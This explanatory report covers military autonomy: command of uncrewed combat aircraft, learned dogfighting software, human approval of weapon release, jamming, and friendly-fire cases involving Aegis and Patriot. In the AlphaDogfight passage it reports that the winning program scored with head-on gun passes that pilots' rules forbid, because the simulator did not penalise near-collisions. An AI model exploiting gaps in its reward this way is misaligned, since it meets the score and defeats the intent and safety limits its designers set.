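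An uncrewed ship has nobody on board to resist a boarding party. In 2022 Iranian forces twice seized small American sail-powered drones, and returned them after US warships intervened. The Code calls for ways to detect intruders, but detection is of limited use if help is a day away. Pirates would find no one to take hostage, but a government may be more tempted to seize an uncrewed ship because there is less risk of bloodshed.

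The legal status of ships with no one aboard is also less clear. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. An uncrewed vessel does not plainly fit that definition, although it may have the immunity that other government ships enjoy. That immunity might not deter another ship's captain from towing it away.

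## Fighter pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

People who oversee uncrewed ships usually sit in a control room, but a fighter pilot who directs an uncrewed aircraft must also fly a jet, perhaps while under missile fire. The pilot therefore cannot steer the uncrewed aircraft as a Predator crew does. Instead, the pilot gives it a task and some limits, and its software works out how to carry out the task.

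The US Air Force calls these aircraft Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. The jets cost less than a fighter and fly alongside one, carrying extra missiles or sensors. Commanders can also send them where they would hesitate to send a pilot.

### One order, from the tablet to the report back

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a drone to patrol an area 60 kilometres ahead and look for enemy aircraft. The pilot selects the drone on a tablet, draws the area, sets an altitude range, marks a zone to avoid and withholds permission to fire. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes tests with an older drone, the MQ-20, in which the order passed from the tablet to GRACE, a computing module in the F-22, and then by radio to the drone.

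Two kinds of software on the drone then divide the work. Mission autonomy turns a basic instruction into a plan, while flight autonomy handles take-off, landing and following a set path, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). For the patrol, mission autonomy would check the fuel, plot a route round the forbidden zone, choose a search pattern and point the sensors. Flight autonomy would move the control surfaces and the throttle to follow that route.

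| Stage | What the machines do | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Send the task and limits to the drone | Choose the drone, the task and the limits |
| Plan | Work out a route and a search pattern | Approve or reject the plan, if the software is set to ask |
| Flight | Follow the route and replan around obstacles | Move the patrol area, tighten the limits or call the drone back |
| Contact | Report an aircraft's position and probable identity | Ask for a closer look, name it as a target or leave it alone |
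| Shot | Prepare a missile and wait | Approve or refuse, and cancel until launch |
| Report | Send back position, fuel, missiles left and the result | Give the next task |

The pilot's role changes during the mission. While the drone patrols, the pilot is on the loop, because the drone keeps going unless the pilot intervenes. The pilot is in the loop for the shot, which needs the pilot's approval. After launch, the pilot can do little to call off the attack, since a modern air-to-air missile homes in on its target with its own radar.

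Orders in actual tests have been about this simple. In early 2026, an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a combat patrol and carry out a simulated engagement, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

Short orders don't cover every situation. If an enemy aircraft appears just outside the patrol area, the drone could follow it, hold its position or ask the pilot. A human wingman would know which to do from the briefing and years of training with the same squadron. For a drone, someone has to decide in advance, and the pilot has to remember that decision.

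### Software that learned to dogfight

Much of the research on AI pilots began with dogfights, in which two aircraft manoeuvre within sight of each other. DARPA chose dogfights because human pilots must also master basic manoeuvres before harder missions.

The software learned mainly by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step, the software observes the situation, picks an action and receives a score, called a reward. Over a very large number of simulated fights, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the expected value of

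r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The software can therefore learn to pass up a poor shot for a better position later. In a dogfight, designers might reward getting behind the opponent and scoring hits, and penalise flying into the ground.

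In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, as *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) recounts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains the approach of the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, which trained separate policies for different parts of a fight and trained software to switch between them as the fight developed.

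The 5–0 score makes the software look more ready than it was. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, while the program received its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can guarantee. The only weapon was a gun. Heron's program also scored with head-on gun attacks. Air Force training rules forbid these because the aircraft might collide, but a simulator penalizes near-collisions only if someone programs it to.

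### From the simulator to the X-62A

AI programs next flew a real jet, the X-62A, which is an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that software can fly it. Two pilots aboard monitor the software and can take over. The programs flew it 12 times in December 2022, but only against simulated opponents, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. DARPA (2023) acknowledged some differences between those flights and the simulations.

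In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, the jets covered 2,000 feet in just over a second. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the programme's 21 flights, according to Defense News (2024).

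That is good evidence that learned software can fly a fast jet safely near another one, though getting there took more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, by the U.S. Air Force's count. It is much weaker evidence that the software can win a dogfight. The Air Force did not reveal who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. The X-62A also had no radar at the time, so the software did not have to find its opponent, and neither side fired real weapons.

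### A Gripen with the pilot on the trigger

In modern air combat, pilots often fire at targets tens of kilometres away that they never see. Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, tested AI in this kind of fight on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Software called Centaur, from the German defence company Helsing, manoeuvred a Gripen E and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D.

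Centaur was also trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The pilot could take back control at any time, and the missile shots were simulated. These flights are more relevant to uncrewed wingmen than the dogfights, because a drone carrying missiles for a fighter would normally fire from a distance. Saab varied the starting distances and speeds, but the flights still pitted one aircraft against another, with no airliners or friendly jets to tell apart from enemies.

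The X-62A and Gripen tests did not cover how a pilot in one aircraft directs another. The pilot who might have to intervene sat in the aircraft the AI was flying and could feel what it was doing, unlike a pilot using a tablet 60 kilometres away.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme

In April 2024, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build its first CCA prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The production versions are called the FQ-42 and FQ-44.

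The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. Every supplier must follow a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), so that one company's software can run on another's drone. This should make it easier to replace bad software. But programs that share a message standard can still behave differently. If two suppliers' programs turn drones back at different fuel levels, a pilot who changes drones could misjudge what the new one will do, much as the *McCain*'s borrowed sailors misjudged an unfamiliar steering console.

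In February 2026, mission software from Collins Aerospace controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. An operator on the ground sent commands, which the software interpreted to direct the aircraft. General Atomics said the software did so "with high accuracy", but gave no figures. In April, an Air Force unit of operators, rather than test pilots and engineers, flew a series of YFQ-44A sorties to work out tactics and maintenance, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026).

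The U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* sets a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Six companies can sell mission software to the programme. Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, are competing to become the main supplier, which the Air Force plans to choose by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs. This unusual arrangement gives pilots some influence over software they will have to trust.

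### Who decides to fire

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A drone fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the programme's drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release one. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the drones can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

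The two statements are compatible if the pilot decides to fire and software then carries out the technical steps, such as passing the target's position to the missile and releasing it. But the "parameters" could also be broader. A pilot might approve any shot at a group of aircraft in a certain area for the next five minutes, rather than one shot at one aircraft. A human would still have made the decision, but the software would pick the targets. US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot, so how narrow the approval has to be depends on how the Air Force keeps its promise.

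A digital target was enough to test the missile's release and its data link to the drone, but not whether the drone's sensors would correctly identify a real aircraft or whether the missile would hit it.

### From one drone to a formation

Crewed fighters flew beside both types of drone in the summer of 2026 but did not control them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October an F-22 pilot controlled one for the first time, giving high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A. The drone's software carried out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The F-22 will be the first fighter to work with the drones in service.

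In November, drones running Shield AI's software flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The same month, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) adds that the Air Force has requested $996.5 million for the programme in fiscal 2027, plus $150 million for advance purchases.

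Two drones of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida at the start of December for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, quote an officer from the Air Force's experimental unit on what it hopes to learn, including "does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" The Air Force wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032, but it is sensible to test such basic functions first.

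### Australia, Turkey, Europe and China

Drones from two other countries have already shot down target drones in tests. In November 2025, the Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet fighter made by the Turkish company Baykar, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile while F-16s flew nearby. A few days later, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed for the Australian air force, shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 missile while working with a crewed fighter and an airborne radar aircraft. Both tests went further than the American ones by completing the attack, although target drones do not fight back or jam radios.

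The MQ-28 also flew with an American F-15EX at the Valiant Shield exercise in 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*). The MQ-28 is not part of the CCA programme.

European companies are further behind. Airbus plans to put its own mission software on the Valkyrie, a drone from the American company Kratos, for the German air force, and the two companies have now flown one in Europe. Helsing is developing its own uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa.

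China showed several large combat drones at a military parade in September 2025. Two months later its air force released video of one, the stealthy GJ-11, flying with two types of crewed fighter. Flying in formation does not prove that the fighters were controlling the drone, as the American flights in the summer of 2026 showed. China has also built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and many analysts expect the second crew member to direct drones.

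### How many drones one person has handled

Officials and companies have suggested anything from three to eight drones for each fighter. The numbers that people have actually directed in flight, in tests that are public, are smaller:

| Test | Who gave the orders | Drones | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2024 | A battle manager aboard a jet trainer | 2 jets under AI control | Mock enemies, simulated missiles |
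| Australia, June 2025 | An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft | 2 real MQ-28s and 1 simulated | A mission against an airborne target |
| Florida, 2025 | The pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E | 2 Valkyries each | Air combat training |
| Nevada, October 2025 | An F-22 pilot | 1 MQ-20 | Mock mission |
| United States, October 2026 | An F-22 pilot | 1 YFQ-44A | Simulated combat tasks |

The operator in Australia, who controlled the most drones, used a workstation and had no aircraft to fly. Of the others, the F-16C pilot provides the best evidence for single-seat fighters, because that pilot had nobody in the cockpit to share the work. But controlling two drones in a planned training scenario is very different from controlling eight in combat.

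Simulators let pilots direct more drones at no risk. German army aviators have directed three drones from a helicopter simulator by assigning them tasks. The cockpit had two seats, so one person could fly while the other managed the drones. In *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem*, MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues (2023) include a diagram of one crewed fighter directing six drones, but it shows a concept, not a test. They criticise such pictures for leaving out the data links, security and training the mission would need.

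The fan-out formula is of limited help in a fight, when every drone may need attention at once. Suppose two groups of aircraft are 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) apart and fly towards each other, both at 300 metres per second. They meet in about two minutes. A pilot who must give each of six drones two orders, at ten seconds per order, would spend all of that time giving orders.

Formation software could reduce this load a lot. If the six drones took orders as two groups of three, the same orders would take 40 seconds. But the pilot would know less about what each drone was doing, and a mistaken order would send three aircraft the wrong way.

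Directing drones also involves handling the data they send back. The fighter's computers have to merge what each drone's sensors detect into one picture, as the F-35's already do with data from other aircraft. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned on 1 December that operators already face an overwhelming mental load (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He compared the right design to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

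The comparison works for giving orders but less well for approving a shot, because a simple screen has to leave things out and a pilot can only question what is on it. In the diversion experiment with 32 airline pilots, most of those who saw only recommendations picked the airport that was about to fill up. A fighter pilot with ten seconds to approve a target has less chance to notice what the software left out.

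### When the enemy jams the link

A drone is most useful well ahead of the fighter, and that is where its radio link is weakest. Radio signals in open air lose strength with the square of distance. If the pilot's radio and an enemy jammer have equal power and similar antennas, the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal at the drone is:

J/S = (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

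Suppose the pilot and the jammer are 120 kilometres apart, with the drone on a line between them:

| Drone's distance from pilot | Distance from jammer | Jamming relative to signal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 100 km | 0.04 |
| 60 km | 60 km | 1 |
| 80 km | 40 km | 4 |

Moving the drone from 20 to 80 kilometres ahead makes the jamming a hundred times stronger relative to the pilot's signal. Narrow radio beams and rapid changes of frequency can offset much of this disadvantage, and a link can work even when the jamming is stronger than the signal. A powerful ground jammer can degrade the link again. The pilot also has reason to transmit as little as possible, because radio signals can reveal a stealth fighter's position.

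Military aircraft cannot always communicate with each other, even when no enemy is interfering. MacAllister and colleagues noted in 2023 that the F-22 and F-35 could not communicate directly because their data links were incompatible, and suggested that the government supply software to translate between systems.

A drone that loses contact with its pilot has to rely on instructions it received earlier. These could tell it to finish its task, circle until the link returns, or go home. A drone that continues may carry out an attack the pilot has since decided against, but if every drone goes home when it loses contact, an enemy can send them all away with a jammer. Patrols and searches are fairly safe to continue, since the drone can report its findings later.

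Weapons are a harder problem because, if a person must approve each shot, a jammed drone cannot fire even when its onboard systems work. Pilots could approve targets before the link fails, but the longer the drone flies on an old approval, the more likely it is that the situation has changed. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, argued in January 2025 that armed drones need tight control over a secure link within line of sight. That would keep a person in charge, but the drones would have to stay closer to whoever controls them. The Air Force has not published results from flights under heavy jamming, so outsiders cannot tell how often it would face this choice.

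### Whether one seat is enough

Lockheed Martin and Boeing each favour the crew size that suits their own fighters. Lockheed Martin, which makes the single-seat F-22 and F-35, believes one pilot can both fly the fighter and direct drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that after the October 2025 flight with an MQ-20, OJ Sanchez, head of the company's Skunk Works research division, described a future in which single-seat aircraft command drones "with simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit". Boeing, which makes the two-seat F-15EX, has promoted its back seat as a place for a drone controller.

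The case for one seat is that the pilot would have little to do. A flight leader already directs human wingmen from a single-seat fighter, mostly with a few words over the radio, and does not supervise how they fly. If drones became as dependable as human wingmen, leading four of them might be no harder than leading three people. AI pilots have improved quickly enough to make this plausible, and they do not get tired.

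Human wingmen help their leader by noticing threats, questioning bad orders and taking over the formation if the leader's jet is hit. A drone that only carries out tasks leaves all of this to one person. The Air Force's earlier trial of one pilot with several Predators worked less well in action, even though those pilots were safely on the ground.

Fighter pilots could share the work of directing drones with operators elsewhere. An operator aboard a radar aircraft could direct the drones until they approached the enemy, then pass them to a fighter pilot for the attack. In August 2026 the U.S. Air Force tried out portable control stations for use near the front, and the American services want to be able to hand drones to one another in flight. Sharing control would spread the workload, but a distant operator needs a longer radio link, and with every transfer two people might misunderstand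 who has control.

Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be central to building pilots' trust in the drones (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). They could also test the single-seat claim directly. The same pilots could fly the same fights with one, two, four and eight drones, with and without jamming, while researchers counted missed threats, wrongly approved targets and losses of the pilot's own jet. Pilots' own opinions would not be enough, because a pilot who has lost track of a drone may not know it. The public evidence supports one or two drones per fighter pilot in planned tests, but not yet three to eight in combat, though the Air Force may already have classified results from such experiments.

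## Weapons that can fire without a further human order

The US Air Force has promised that a person will decide whether its new drones release a weapon. But since 1980, when the US Navy put the Phalanx gun into service, warship crews have been able to let it fire at incoming missiles without approving each shot. A 2021 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, traces this kind of automation back to the air-defence computers the United States began building in the 1950s. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with an automatic mode that people supervise.

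### Inside the Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles that have got past everything else. It has a 20-millimetre gun and its own radars, and it deals with an attack in five steps:

1. The search radar detects an object and measures its distance, speed and direction.
2. The computer checks whether the object's movement fits that of a threat to the ship.
3. A second radar tracks the object while the gun aims ahead of it.
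4. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second, and the computer corrects the aim by comparing the rounds' path with the target's.
5. The computer works out whether the target is destroyed, then looks for the next one.

In automatic mode the machine does all five. According to the U.S. Navy, no other close-in weapon in service can perform the whole sequence by itself. The crew can switch to manual mode, in which a sailor has to fire, or order the gun to hold fire, so that it keeps searching and tracking but does not shoot. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, lists two control panels, one local and one remote.

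The Phalanx gun's computer selects targets mainly by how they move, so it cannot reliably tell whose they are. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released a cloud of radar-reflecting strips to confuse an enemy missile. A Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. But the gun can also save a ship when few other defences would. In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have hit the ship in about five seconds.

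### Rules that an Aegis crew sets beforehand

Aegis connects a ship's main radar, computers and longer-range missiles. The U.S. Navy designed it as one system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets, according to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

The crew controls much of it through doctrine statements, which are rules for what the computer does when a track meets certain conditions. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists some of the rules active on the cruiser USS *Vincennes*. One labelled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another alerted an operator to any aircraft approaching at a range of 15 to 30 miles.

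Rules like these can also control firing. In manual operation, people order each step of an attack. With more automation, Aegis prepares the attack and a person gives the order to fire. In the most automatic setting, "auto-special", it launches missiles at any tracked object that fits the rules unless somebody stops it. The captain decides in advance what kinds of object to attack, where, and how long the setting stays on, and the computer selects the individual targets. The crew can switch the setting off or use a physical key to block firing, but neither can recall a missile that has already been launched.

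### Why the crew has so little time

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres is approximately:

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the Earth. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres:

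d = 4.12 (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 28 km

A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second takes about 31 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of that time to decide, because their own missile needs time to reach the target. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres per second. The distance from the ship at which it meets the incoming missile depends on how long the crew waits:

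| Delay before launch | Incoming missile at 300 m/s | Incoming missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 km | 13.8 km |
| 10 seconds | 18.5 km | 9.3 km |
| 20 seconds | 16.2 km | 4.8 km |
| 30 seconds | 14.0 km | 0.3 km |

A crew can spend half a minute checking the slower missile and still have time for a second shot if the first misses, but a 20-second delay against the faster one leaves time for one shot at most. Forces News reports that Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy commander, estimates that crews in the Red Sea may have less than 20 seconds to decide.

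The need for automatic fire therefore depends on the speed and number of the missiles, and on how early the crew learns of them. A radar aircraft at 7,000 metres has a horizon of about 354 kilometres for the same missile. If its radar can distinguish the missile from the waves at that range, a crew facing the slower type gains almost 20 minutes. Earlier warning can sometimes help the crew as much as a faster machine would, provided the aircraft is in place and its radar works.

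### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. The Airbus was flying its usual route to Dubai. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis did not select the target or fire by itself. The captain made the decision, and the crew went through the firing sequence by hand. Department of Defense investigators later compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported and remembered:

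| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | A type that civil and military aircraft both use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The mistake about the signal came from a separate device that an operator used to query aircraft. He had pointed it at Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and left it set to that range for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. The device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and most of the team accepted this. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner answered none of the ship's radio warnings,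 probably because its pilots were not listening on those frequencies.

In the last half-minute, a sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He told investigators that he had relied on people he trusted. The large shared screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the only way to tell was to compare successive numbers on a small display.

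The investigators thought that stress had led the sailor to fit the data to the attack he expected. Samuel Cox, a Navy historian, suggests another cause in *The Fog of War* (2018). Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a US Navy jet that was descending far away. Cox believes that the captain asked about the old number and was given accurate data on the jet instead of the airliner. The investigation did not reach this conclusion, but its timeline lists the aircraft with the old number at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported. If Cox is right, a confusing design contributed to an error that the official report attributed to people.

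The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely to have determined the captain's decision to fire, because so much else seemed to fit an attack.

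An automatic Aegis would not necessarily have spared the airliner. The local command had told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", a practice Crist ordered it to correct. The airliner was flying towards the ship and not answering. An Aegis set to fire at any assumed enemy within ten miles would have destroyed it even with perfect data.

The captain of the USS *Sides*, a less advanced frigate nearby, noticed that the aircraft was climbing and giving off no fighter radar signals, and correctly judged that it was not a threat. Cox writes that the captain took it for an airliner but did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than he had.

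### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, software in Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, classified two friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews did not catch the error.

On 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the jet's friend-or-foe transponder, which should have identified it to the battery, had failed. The investigators found that the battery's crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew was inexperienced and had no direct link to its battalion headquarters to ask about friendly aircraft, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The software had mistaken the Tornado for a radar-homing missile,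 a type the Iraqis never fired at coalition ground forces during the war.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy battery.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. But the board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack better than this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

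At that ratio, even software that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its targets would have been friendly aircraft. The board made a similar point about the roughly 60 batteries, which together had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

The board's main remedy was to give operators more control. That would do little against automation bias unless the operators also had better information. The board warned that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. It also wanted the military to repair the friend-or-foe equipment, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and to set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. These fixes would give the crew evidence that did not come from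 the software they were supposed to be checking.

### A Super Hornet over the Red Sea

By December 2024, Aegis had received decades of upgrades. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had one of the most modern versions in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. The ship ran air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. On the night of 21–22 December, Houthi forces in Yemen fired drones and cruise missiles at the group while American jets were returning from a mission.

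The *Gettysburg* fired at two of those jets within about a minute, having mistaken them for cruise missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts what happened next. The two people in the first F/A-18 watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet almost five minutes passed before the officer monitoring the battle gave an order to cease fire.

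Several systems that should have identified the jets were not working properly:

- The ship's friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly. A new watch team had just come on duty and did not know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).
- The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening.
- The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
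- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that night's mission. The investigation still held the captain responsible. It found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that his team could not help him regain situation awareness.

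As on the *Vincennes*, a person decided to fire, but this time the equipment also gave poor information. The crew expected the identification systems to work, so they took the absence of a friendly signal as a sign of danger, when in fact the system was broken. The Navy found the same fault in the friend-or-foe software on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis. The fault matters even more for automatic fire, because a ship set to attack unidentified tracks would act on the missing signal before anyone could question it.

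### Munitions that search for radars

Weapons for attack have used similar automation for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, groups Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot with munitions like the Israeli Harpy because all of them can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot. Unlike Phalanx, which fires at objects approaching its ship, a Harpy searches for a target.

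The Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Before launch, a person chooses the area to search and the kinds of radar to attack. The munition can then search for hours, and it dives on a radar whose signal matches its instructions.

A military radar is a fairly distinctive target because civilians are unlikely to own anything that emits a similar signal. But the signal does not show whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside a school, or whether people have arrived since the weapon was launched. The defenders can also escape the weapon by switching the radar off.

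The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, promotes it as needing no guidance after launch. Combat use of its successor, the Harop, is better documented. Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in 2020. However, the Harop can send video to an operator, who can pick the target or call off the attack, so those strikes are little evidence of how well a munition chooses targets by itself.

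The evidence from Libya is also weaker than many accounts suggest. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces there had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had selected a target alone. The Kargu-2's maker has said that an operator has to choose the target.

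### The last stretch to a target in Ukraine

In Ukraine, pilots steer most small attack drones by live video. The link often fails near the target, where enemy jammers are closest and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Final-approach software is meant to finish the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it.

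If the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from the target and flying at 25 metres per second, nobody can stop it for the last 20 seconds. The pilot has already chosen the target and the time of the attack, and the software chooses only the path. But the software may lose the marked vehicle behind trees and then follow a similar one. The pilot also cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the vehicle during those 20 seconds.

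Other software recognises types of objects, such as tanks, and can point them out to the pilot. The same ability could let a drone search an area and pick its own target. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could do this. This is an enemy's account of how the drone works, and it does not show how often the V2U has attacked a target that no pilot chose.

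Both sides have used final-approach guidance in combat, but how much it helps is less certain. In 2024 an official at Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology programme that promotes such guidance, estimated that ordinary piloted drones hit 30 to 50 per cent of their targets and predicted that drones with AI would hit about 80 per cent. A fair test would compare drones with and without the software against similar targets under similar jamming, and would also count the wrong objects they hit. No results from such a test were public by late 2026.

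Some drones can resist jamming without this autonomy. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and commands instead of a radio signal. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it lets the pilot watch and steer until impact.

The weapons leave quite different choices to the machine:

| Weapon | What a person has already chosen | What the machine chooses |
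|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | When to turn the mode on, and when to hold fire | Which incoming object to shoot, and when |
| Aegis on "auto-special" | The rules for attacking, and how long they apply | Which tracks fit the rules, and when to launch |
| Radar-homing munition | The search area, the kinds of radar and the launch time | Which radar to attack, and when |
| Drone with final-approach guidance | The particular target, and when to attack it | The path over the last stretch |
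| Drone that searches by itself | The area, the kind of object and the launch time | Which object to attack, and when |

The table's middle column can overstate how much people decide. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, argues that autonomy exists both on individual platforms and in the software that connects them. If that software finds a target and assigns it to a drone, a pilot who accepts the assignment may have decided less than the table suggests.

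### Missiles at sea and people in a town

Automatic defence at sea is the easiest case for a weapon of this kind, and an attack in a town is close to the hardest:

| | Defence against missiles at sea | Attack in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A fast object heading for the ship | A vehicle or person that may look like many others |
| Surroundings | Mostly open water and sky, though friendly jets and airliners may be near | Homes, traffic and people, often within metres |
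| Duration | Seconds for each attack, with the crew present | From seconds on a final approach to hours of searching |
| Chance to abort | The crew can hold fire until launch | None after the link fails |
| Cost of waiting | The missile may hit the ship | The target may escape, or attack later |

Flight 655 and the Super Hornets showed that the sea is not always a simple environment. Commanders can make it simpler by keeping friendly aircraft in agreed corridors and turning on automatic fire only when an attack is likely, but they have far less control over who is on a street.

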